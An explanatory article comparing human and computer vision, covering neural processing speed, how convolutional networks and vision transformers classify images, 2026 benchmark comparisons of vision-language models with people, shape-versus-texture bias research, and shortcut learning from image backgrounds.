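# How Computer Vision Differs from Human Vision, and What Happens When It Replaces Human Judgment

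## How do people and machines turn an image into a judgment?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that builds systems to extract information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, whose face it shows, or whether a scan contains a tumour. The field began in the 1960s as an attempt to imitate human sight. In 1966 some researchers thought undergraduates could spend a summer attaching a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what was in front of the camera. Programs came near human accuracy in naming everyday objects only after 2012. Since then hospitals, police forces and carmakers have used software for some of the visual work people used to do.

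Much of the work of turning an image into a judgment is classification, which means assigning an input to one of a set of categories. A person who glances at a photograph and says "dog" is a classifier, and so is a program that labels it "dog". This section follows one photograph through both kinds of classifier. The photograph shows a brown dog in a sheep field, its hind legs behind tall grass.

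### Inside the viewer

The eye sees only a small part of the photograph sharply at any moment, because sharp vision depends on the fovea, a small region of the retina that covers only a few degrees of the visual field. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) note in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* that the density of cones, the receptors for fine detail and colour, falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees. People make up for this by moving their eyes about two to four times a second, according to *Rapid visual adaptation persists across saccades*, but they do not scan the whole scene. Beatson and colleagues describe a person making a peanut butter sandwich who looked almost entirely at the jar, the knife, the bread and the hands. Someone looking at the dog will probably fixate on its head and leave most of the field unexamined.

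Signals from the retina pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the ventral stream, a chain of areas in the visual cortex on which object recognition depends. Kar and DiCarlo (2024), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, give these figures for the centre of gaze, from work on monkeys:

| Area | Typical response time | Width of the field one neuron covers | What its neurons respond to |
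|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 50 ms | about 1° | edges at a particular angle |
| V2 | about 60 ms | about 2° | textures |
| V4 | about 70 ms | about 4° | curves |
| Inferior temporal cortex (IT) | about 90 ms | about 10° | whole things, such as faces and bodies |

The labels in the last column come mostly from hand-made test images, and IT neurons prove much more varied when researchers show natural photographs. The general order is well established, though. The outline of the dog's back excites neurons in V1, and about 40 ms later neurons in IT respond to something closer to a whole animal. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, called this a "largely feedforward" cascade, meaning that signals mostly pass from one area to the next without waiting for feedback from later areas.

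Experiments with animal photographs show how quickly people can turn an image into a judgment. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), volunteers decided whether a photograph they had never seen, shown for just 20 ms, contained an animal. From about 150 ms, electrical recordings from the scalp differed between trials with and without an animal, so the visual part of the decision was over by then. In *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements* (2006), Kirchner and Thorpe flashed two scenes side by side and asked 15 people to move their eyes to the one with an animal. They chose correctly 90.1% of the time, with a median delay of 228 ms, and the earliest eye movements that beat chance came at 120 ms. Since an eye movement takes 20 to 25 ms to prepare, the brain needed only about 100 ms to process the scenes. Individual minimums ranged from 120 to 230 ms. Participants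 did as well on new photographs as on ones they had seen many times, so they weren't relying on memory of particular pictures.

A hundred milliseconds gives signals little time to travel back and forth between brain areas. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, counts up to ten stages between the retina and the high-level temporal cortex, which leaves each neuron time to fire once or perhaps twice. In a test VanRullen describes, participants had to respond whenever they saw the letter P. On some trials a P appeared for 26 ms and a B or an R then replaced it for another 26 ms, and participants consciously saw only the second letter. Their fastest correct responses were nevertheless based on the P. More than 100 ms later, their responses began to match what they had consciously seen. VanRullen concludes that awareness requires feedback from later areas to earlier ones,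 but this is an inference, because the experiment measured only the delay, not the feedback.

The brain certainly has the connections it needs for feedback. Every forward connection in the ventral stream runs alongside at least one that is not forward, according to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate what feedback does. They showed people pictures of 24 everyday objects and followed each picture with a mask, a burst of texture images, either 17 ms or 600 ms later. An early mask disrupts feedback and is usually assumed to leave the first pass intact. Brain activity in the two conditions diverged from about 100 ms and differed most at around 200 ms. Participants still got about 79% of a two-choice task right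 with the early mask, against about 88% with the late one, so the first pass seems to account for most of people's accuracy when an object is in plain view. Recognizing a partly covered object, like the dog in the grass, is harder. Brain responses specific to such an object arise 50 to 100 ms later than for one in plain view, according to *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*.

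Knowledge of the scene helps with such cases. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* gives the example of a car, which people recognise more easily on a road than on a lake. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021), in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, found that participants named degraded objects within a fitting scene about as well as intact objects alone (76.7% against 75.8%). In an earlier experiment with similar pictures, people who saw the degraded objects without any scene got 37% right. Wischnewski and Peelen also used magnetic pulses to disturb one brain region at a time. Recognition from context got worse when the pulse hit a scene-processing region 160–200 ms after the picture appeared, and worsened most when it hit an object-processing region at 260–300 ms. The order suggests that the brain works out the scene first and uses it to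 identify the object, although the late effect might instead come from continued processing within the object region.

Judgments also depend on what is at stake. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, each observer has a criterion, the amount of evidence they require before answering "yes". *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust this criterion according to the payoffs of being right and wrong. Given the same evidence, a farmer with newborn lambs will call an unclear shape a dog more readily than a hiker will.

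### Visual intuition

A viewer who says "dog" can give reasons if asked, but did not work through them to reach the answer. Intuition in this sense is fast recognition built on experience, which people often cannot put into words. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Simon had studied chess with William Chase, and they estimated that a master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. The paper also describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how, but when interviewers asked them about specific incidents, they described a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature.

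Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, showed chest X-rays for 200 ms to 16 radiologists, each of whom had examined over 10,000 such images, and to 18 final-year medical students. Only the radiologists told normal from abnormal better than chance. Turning the images upside down made them worse, and a longer look of 500 ms helped them only with upright images. When the researchers instead marked one spot and asked whether it was a nodule, inversion made no difference. The radiologists seem to have acquired a sense of how a whole chest should look. This skill does not carry over to ordinary scenes and objects, where earlier studies found that radiologists did no better than other people at similar tasks.

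Feeling certain is a poor guide to whether someone has such a skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman was convinced he could predict how officer candidates would perform, but the results from officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Recognising dogs meets both conditions for almost everyone.

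### Inside the network

A computer receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. The grid's resolution is the same in the grass as on the dog's face, because it has no fovea, and the program processes all of it at once.

A neural network converts those numbers into a judgment through layers of simple arithmetic. In a convolutional network, the kind behind the advances of 2012, the layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is 0 over a uniform patch of grass. At the edge of the dog's shoulder, where the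 pixel values are 20 in the left column and 200 in the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 20 = 540, so this filter detects vertical edges. Filters in the next layer take these sums as input and can respond to corners and textures, and filters in later layers can respond to something like an ear or a muzzle. The network also applies a non-linear step between layers, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. Without this step, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single layer.

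These networks resemble the ventral stream by design. Kar and DiCarlo trace the design to the finding that neurons in the early visual areas repeat the same preferences at every location, stage upon stage. But neuroscience could not supply the values of the weights, and for some forty years no model of this family solved object recognition, until larger sets of labelled photographs, faster computers and better methods of tuning the weights became available. Even with a shared layout, networks and people may use different cues. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) warn in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that the two can perform alike while computing very differently.

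Many newer systems use attention instead of sliding filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for instance 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, the program calculates how relevant each patch is to every other and updates each one with a mix of them all, weighted by relevance. In a photo of a dog, the patch with the ear can therefore use information from the patch with the tail from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers before one filter's reach includes both.

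The last layer produces one score for each category. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for category $i$, and the sum runs over all categories. If the scores are 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat, raising *e* (about 2.718) to each gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result. The outputs always add up to 1, so even a photograph of a teapot would be classified as some mixture of dog, wolf and cat.

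Before a system can act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection. If a camera over the sheep field alerts the farmer whenever the "dog" score exceeds 0.5, this photograph triggers an alert. With a threshold of 0.8 it does not, even though the image and the network are the same.

The weights come from training. Developers start with random weights and a large set of examples with known answers, called the training data. For each example, the program computes the outputs and then a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the output for the correct category. For the dog above, the penalty is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41; if the right answer had been wolf, it would have been 1.41. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to shrink the penalty a little. Here the changes raise the dog score and lower the other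 two, the wolf's more than the cat's. After millions of such steps, the filters detect whatever in the training data helps predict the answers, without anyone having specified what that should be.

A classifier of this kind can only choose from a list of categories that its developers fixed in advance. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the photograph into lists of numbers in the same format that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, applying a softmax over its whole vocabulary at each step. Developers train such models on very large collections of text and of images paired with text, so a user can ask what breed the dog is, or whether it looks likely to chase the sheep, without anyone retraining the model.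 However, because the model answers in a sentence, it gives no ready-made score for "dog" on which to set a threshold.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the farmer tests the camera on 200 photographs, half of which contain a dog, with these invented results at a threshold of 0.5:

| | Dog in the photograph | No dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 (hits) | 5 (false alarms) |
| **No alert** | 10 (misses) | 95 (correct rejections) |

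Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects, here 90% (90 out of 100). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes over, here 95% (95 out of 100). A false alarm is an alert when no dog is present, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, here 5%. Sensitivity and specificity each use only one column, so they do not depend on how common dogs are. The share of alerts that are correct does depend on it, and would drop sharply in a field where dogs rarely appear.

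Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the false alarms to 1 and the hits to 70, which would raise specificity to 99% and lower sensitivity to 70%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a dead lamb is compared with a wasted walk up the hill, and the same comparison shifts a human observer's criterion.

Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate the ability to tell two classes apart from the choice of where to draw the line. It is the difference between the average evidence from cases and from non-cases, divided by the spread of the evidence, and guessing gives 0. (Confusingly, psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity" too.) The camera's d′ is about 2.9 at either threshold. Bilalić and colleagues cite an early experiment in which experienced radiologists who saw an X-ray for 200 ms scored about 1, roughly the result of catching 70% of the abnormal images while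 wrongly flagging 30% of the normal ones.

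## Which visual tasks can machines do as well as people?

By late 2026, the best general-purpose models could read text, interpret charts and reason about flat layouts about as well as people. They still trailed people, sometimes badly, at counting many things, following a line through a tangle and telling one type of cell from another. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and compare a model's score with that of people who answered the same questions. The results depend on which questions are included and what the models and people are allowed to do to answer them, so the same model can perform nearly as well as people in one study and far worse in another.

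### Scores across 55 benchmarks

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision-language models in September on 34 visual abilities, using 55 existing benchmarks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. Each received the same images and instructions. The researchers took human scores from the benchmarks instead of testing people themselves, so the scores come from different groups of people. Many abilities have no human score.

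GPT-6 Astra came first on 32 of the 34 abilities. The table compares it with people on twelve of them, ordered from its largest lead to its largest deficit.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Scientific questions with images | 86.8 | 88.6 |
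| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Leads of 0.1 and 0.2 points are ties. The lead in mathematics probably comes more from calculation than from sight. All six models read text well, scoring at least 93.8, but on logic puzzles the runner-up to GPT-6 Astra scored only 67.5. Rasheed and colleagues favoured hard benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve, so the 77.0 for visual recognition does not mean that the model misnames a quarter of ordinary photographs.

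Machines' visual abilities can vary widely within one field, such as medicine. On questions about medical images, which test medical knowledge as well as eyesight, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 and people scored 45.5. The pathology test required the model to outline cell nuclei in images of tissue and label each nucleus by type. GPT-6 Astra could find and outline nuclei but had trouble telling the types apart, especially the rarer ones. The score averages over types, so rare types count as much as common ones. Even a program built for this task scored only 57.1, while people scored 82.0.

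Where no human score existed, the researchers compared the models with specialised software. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 on object detection, against 78.4 for a dedicated detector. But its depth estimates had about 1.4 times the error of a specialised program, and its 3D reconstructions about 2.3 times. When it directed an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result looked plausible but showed five pins instead of four. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that these models interpret images better than they measure or reproduce them. Longer reasoning raised some scores, at up to 13 times the cost. Tools helped with counting, where the model did better if it first pointed to each object and then counted the points.

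### Tasks that people find easy

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains 2,876 short-answer questions that people can answer by looking at an image. Three adults reviewed each question without seeing any model's answer, and the researchers kept it only if all three answered correctly. The adults had 60 seconds per question and could zoom in. The researchers also dropped questions that a reader could answer without the image, and then those that were already easy for models.

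GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models, at 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8-Max at 63.9%. One question asked for the text in a jagged speech bubble, which read "cirto". Four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, had three tries each, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". The models apparently gave the word that would fit such a bubble instead of the letters in it. Another question asked how many rings in a picture matched the colour of a marked one. The correct answer was 106, but GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right.

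The ring question also raises doubt about the claim that people find every item easy. Counting 106 rings within a minute means counting nearly two a second, although Su and colleagues say they simplified, rewrote or removed questions that needed extensive manual counting.

*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, also in November, on 54 classic computer vision tasks. In one, the model had to trace the glands in a microscope image of tissue. It could look at the image repeatedly and zoom in, but then had to write a program that drew the outlines. The program had no access to the image when it ran, so the model could not pass the work to ready-made image software. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all found the 11 glands, and scored 65.0, 59.0 and 39.7 for how well they drew them. Qwen 3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips and scored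 3.5.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100 across all 54 tasks, and the other two leaders scored 60.2 each. The top three earned 72 to 85% of the credit for getting the general content right, but only 60 to 67% for placing it with pixel accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon did much worse on real images (40.8) than on computer-generated ones (73.8), although the two groups contained different tasks. Most tasks used a single image and each model tried each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

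The widest gap between people and machines is on tasks that nobody can solve at a glance. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 such tasks with five images each. One image shows a tangled rope with lettered points along it, and the task is to list the letters in order from a green "S" to the rope's far end. Three people, working without help, averaged 96.1% over the 85 images and took about half a minute per image. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

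People solved the rope task every time, and the models never did. Across this and two similar route-following tasks, no model traced a complete route in 18 test runs with various models and settings. The models usually went wrong within the first step or two, so the failures were not caused by accuracy declining gradually over long routes. In counting tasks they tended to undercount, and by more as the number of items increased.

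These results date from July, and Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra. It might well do better, since it scored 84.0% on the 25 line-tracing questions of HumanSightBench, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.0%. Those questions differ from the rope task, and models had three tries at them, so the higher score does not show that GPT-6 Astra could follow the rope. But it does make the 10.6% a poor guide to what machines could do by the end of the year.

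### Why the results differ so much

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 for counting in the September study and 27.5 in HumanSightBench. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. For example, a person and a model might each get 95% of 1,000 questions right but miss different ones. If researchers kept only the 950 questions the person got right, then removed 850 that the model also got right, the person would score 100% on the remaining 100 and the model 50%, although they scored the same on the full set.

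Su and colleagues selected questions in roughly this way. They do not say which models they used for the screening or where they set the cut-off. They also warn that the scores do not show how often models fail in everyday use, so their benchmark is better evidence that certain failures exist than that they are common.

ActiveVision is difficult without this kind of filtering because its images are hard to describe briefly. Twenty dots at random positions have 190 spatial relations between pairs, far more than a sentence or two can record. People don't need to record these relations, because they can look again at any part of the picture. The models encode the picture once and reason from that encoding. In principle they could still attend to different parts of the encoding as they reason, so the question is whether they do. Giving GPT-5.5 more room to reason raised its cost per image nearly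 a hundredfold, but its score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. The lower score is no better than the one it got from the questions without the images.

Zhang and colleagues also let three models write and run their own image-processing code and look at the results. With these tools, Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 24.7%. Each image took an average of 12 to 15 minutes, compared with about half a minute for a person. The code worked well for comparing shapes but badly for following paths. In a hedge maze, for example, one program mistook a shadowed stretch of hedge for open path and connected the wrong pair of openings. The model looked at the marked-up picture and accepted the route, although a person glancing at it would have seen that the line ran through a hedge.

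MarrBench had almost the opposite rules. Its models could look at the images as often as they liked within a time limit, but they could not use programs to process them. GPT-6.1 Sol requested 94 views per task on average. On tracing the blood vessels of the retina, the best general-purpose model scored 18.8, while a specialised network with direct access to the image scored 97.5. A hospital could use the specialised network, so the 18.8 shows how well one model sees without tools and understates what machines can do on this task.

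The scoring rule can matter as much as the task. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 25 models write free descriptions of 1,038 detailed images. Each image came with about four essential facts, and a description that got any of them wrong scored zero. A model that got each fact right 90% of the time, independently, would pass on only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of images. The best model scored 70%. HumanSightBench is more lenient and counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right. A model with a 30% chance of success on each try would also score $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$. If the tries are independent, GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% corresponds to an accuracy on a single try of anywhere from about 30% to 65.6%.

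Human scores vary in quality too. ActiveVision's human scores come from three people, and MarrBench has none. HumanSightBench gives no overall human score because it kept only questions that all three reviewers had answered correctly. Those reviewers could zoom into the original image, while some models received a resized copy. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers scrutinise machine scores closely and human scores hardly at all. It warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

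### Giving both sides the same constraints

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a remedy from the study of infants and animals, which is to separate performance from competence. Performance is what a creature does in a given situation, and competence is its underlying knowledge or ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer when psychologists show them an object floating without support, as if surprised. They seem to have some grasp of how objects fall but to lack the muscle control to act on it.

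People and machines also work under different constraints. For example, people see fine detail only at the center of their gaze, while a machine may have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone therefore recommends placing human-like limits on machines, placing machine-like limits on people, and fitting the form of the task to each. These changes remove superficial differences, so any that remain are more likely to be real. For example, chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim still learned only some words and short phrases, and never the grammar.

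By this reasoning, the ActiveVision results with tools count against the July models. Although code gave them another way to reach the answer, all three failed every image in a task that required counting tangled loops. The test is not conclusive, since writing image-processing code for cluttered pictures is itself hard. MarrBench has the same problem to a greater degree. Few people could write, from memory, a program that draws eleven irregular gland outlines accurately, so a low score there may reflect the awkward way of answering as much as poor vision.

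Testing people and machines under equal constraints is a good way to find out whether they see in similar ways. It is less useful to a hospital or a carmaker, because a radiologist does not have to decide in a fifth of a second and a car's software does not have to see through a fovea. Hospitals and carmakers learn more by comparing people and machines under their actual working conditions, with whatever time and tools each would have.

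Psychologists at the University of Plymouth followed Firestone's advice in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026). They used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from odd angles and in unexpected places. In one experiment, 25 people saw each photograph for 50 or 200 ms, followed immediately by a mask, and chose among ten categories. They got 86% right at 50 ms and 92% at 200 ms. CoCa, a 2022 model that learned from images paired with text, chose among essentially the same categories. It did slightly better than people did at 50 ms and about as well as they did at 200 ms. Vision transformers also came close to people or matched them, but older convolutional networks did worse.

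The results changed when the researchers removed the list of choices. People now typed any single word for the object, while the models chose among 1,000 labels because most of them could not answer any other way. With the whole scene in view, people who saw it for 50 ms got 71% right, CoCa got 70%, and people who could look for as long as they wanted got 94%. Whether the machine equals people or trails them by 24 points therefore depends on how long people could look.

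This comparison is not perfectly even either. The naming experiment used only photographs that eight volunteers had all named identically, which favours people for the same reason as the screening in HumanSightBench. CoCa is also several years older than the models in the other studies, so its 70% illustrates how much viewing time and answer format matter but doesn't measure how well current systems recognise objects. In a third experiment, 398 people chose among nine categories after a 50 ms view and averaged 86%. CoCa and one of the vision transformers beat that average, but some people may have scored much higher or lower than it.

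## Do machines rely on the same visual cues as people?

A cue is any property of an image that helps a classifier choose a category. In a photograph of a cat, the cues usually include the animal's outline, fur and colours, and perhaps the sofa it is lying on. In ordinary photographs the cues point to the same category, so researchers cannot tell from a correct answer which ones the classifier used. To find out, they make images in which the cues conflict, or remove one cue and measure how far accuracy falls.

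### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known images in which shape and texture conflict. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised far better than networks did. But networks do badly on almost any unfamiliar kind of picture, so this result did not show which cue they used. The researchers then combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin by style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50, a convolutional network widely used at the time, assigned 71% of its output to "tabby cat" for the original photograph. For the cat with elephant skin, it assigned 64% to "Indian elephant" and almost all the rest to a lemur and a black swan.

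The full set contained 1,280 images from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. People saw each image for 300 ms, followed by a mask, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, so the researchers converted the networks' answers to the same 16.

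The result is a number called shape bias. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape, counting only answers that match either its shape or its texture. An observer who gives the shape 45 times in 100, the texture 15 times and something else 40 times has a shape bias of 45/60, or 75%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

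The training data explain much of this. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of an object. Its top five guesses still included the right ImageNet category 70% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning what whole objects look like. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the category. The same ResNet-50 architecture had a shape bias of 81% when trained on these pictures.

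### Problems with the measure

Later researchers have questioned how much of the difference came from the test itself. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads texture over the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image, so it receives much more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. When they smoothed surfaces but kept edges, ResNet-50 retained 80% of its original accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recognises objects mainly by texture. However, the filter removed only about half of the fine surface variation, so some texture remained.

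A second problem is that shape bias is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A model can also raise its score by getting worse at textures. Many of the textures were hard for people too. When 88 people tried to name what the original images showed, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they couldn't recognise the texture.

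Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that show a clean shape or a clean texture, and scored each model by how high the right answer ranked among all its possible labels. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images but 0.49, almost exactly balanced, on the new ones. The tests differ slightly, since the new one measures how well a network can use each cue alone and the old one measures which cue it follows when both are present. Even so, the claim that networks of that generation relied on little besides texture was too strong.

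### How far the gap has closed

Newer models rely more on shape in the original test. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the cat-elephant images to vision-language models of the time and asked them to pick an answer from a list. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Many of these models used the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions and scored about 60% by itself. Changing the wording of the instruction could move the shape bias between 49% and 72%.

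In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested an open version of CLIP at successive stages of training, from random weights to the 65th pass through the training data. The model's texture bias was strong early on and then declined. The accuracy it lost when random noise was added to the images also declined, while it kept getting better at naming objects. The study covers only one model, and the two declines may have different causes. It also does not explain why further training favours shape. Captions may be part of the reason, because they describe what is in a picture and rarely mention surface texture.

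Blurring the image closes the gap on this test almost completely. Google's image generator Imagen, when researchers used it as a classifier, had a shape bias of 99%, and some of them suspected that learning to generate images had taught it what objects look like as wholes. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed something more mundane. Imagen first shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which discards fine detail. They blurred the test images slightly and gave them to an ordinary classifier, a large open version of CLIP, without retraining it:

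| | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The blurred model also made mistakes on more of the same images as people did. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to blurring in the human visual system. The eye's optics and early visual processing weaken fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 ms, as in these tests. The blur that worked best closely matched human sensitivity at that duration.

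This explains why Imagen scored so high, but it is less clear that it explains why people favor shape. Blurring destroys the texture, so the model has little except shape left to use. Someone who takes their time over the cat-elephant picture can see the wrinkled skin, and would presumably still call it a cat. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times, at which people become more sensitive to finer detail. The model also lost six points of accuracy as its shape bias increased, because the fine detail had been helping it.

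A larger comparison found other differences in the cues that people and models use. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (November 2026) made seven kinds of image with conflicting cues and collected ten human answers for each. One kind combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, while four open vision-language models did so 42% to 60% of the time. When the researchers wrote the name of one object across a picture of another, people chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time and the four models did so 57% to 93% of the time, so the writing distracted some models less than it distracted people. These models were of modest size, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

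An instruction could make these models follow the written word almost every time, but when told to use coarse or fine detail, all four did so at most 68% of the time. The researchers then tested what information the image encoder passes to the language model. Several of the cues that the models had failed to use on instruction were too faint there for the language model to select. When the researchers trained a few extra inputs to the encoder, leaving the model itself unchanged, they could steer it to either kind of detail 87% to 99% of the time.

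None of these tests shows whether a model recognises how the parts of an object fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. The tiles might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it names both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine categories succeeds about once in 81 tries. Two vision transformers with ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75% scored 24% and 78% on this test. The first had learned from category labels and the second, Google's SigLIP, from captions. The best models scored close to people. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, was also among the top models, so a model can develop this ability without language.

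Doshi and colleagues also found that DINOv2's score depends on exchanging information between distant patches of the image. The score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its near neighbours, but barely changed when each patch could use only distant ones. Training on repainted images greatly raised shape bias but hardly changed this score. A shape bias of 81% in a network trained on repainted ImageNet therefore does not mean that the network learned to recognise whole objects as people do.

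### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Backgrounds are a common example. Waterbirds is a collection of images in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, and the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, trained an ordinary network on it and tested every combination:

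| | Against water | Against land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, correct | 77% | 13% |
| Landbirds, correct | 41% | 95% |

Random guessing between two categories would be right 50% of the time. The network was right only 13% of the time on waterbirds shown against land, so it was largely classifying the background. Adding knowledge from a language model during training raised this to 20% at best.

Training rewards shortcuts because the penalty depends only on the network's answer, not on the cues it used. Suppose 95 of every 100 waterbirds in the training data appear against water, and 95 of every 100 landbirds appear against land. At each step, a photograph changes the network in proportion to 1 minus the output for the correct category. At the start, the network gives each category about 0.5, so every photograph has a weight of about 0.5. Water is easy to detect because it fills much of the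 picture, and the network may soon give "waterbird" 0.95 whenever water is present and 0.05 when it is not. The 95 typical waterbird photographs then have a weight of only 0.05 each, while the five exceptions have a weight of 0.95 each. The average weight is 0.095, so the pressure to learn about the birds themselves has fallen to about a fifth of what it was. Half of that pressure comes from the five exceptions, which a large network can memorise.

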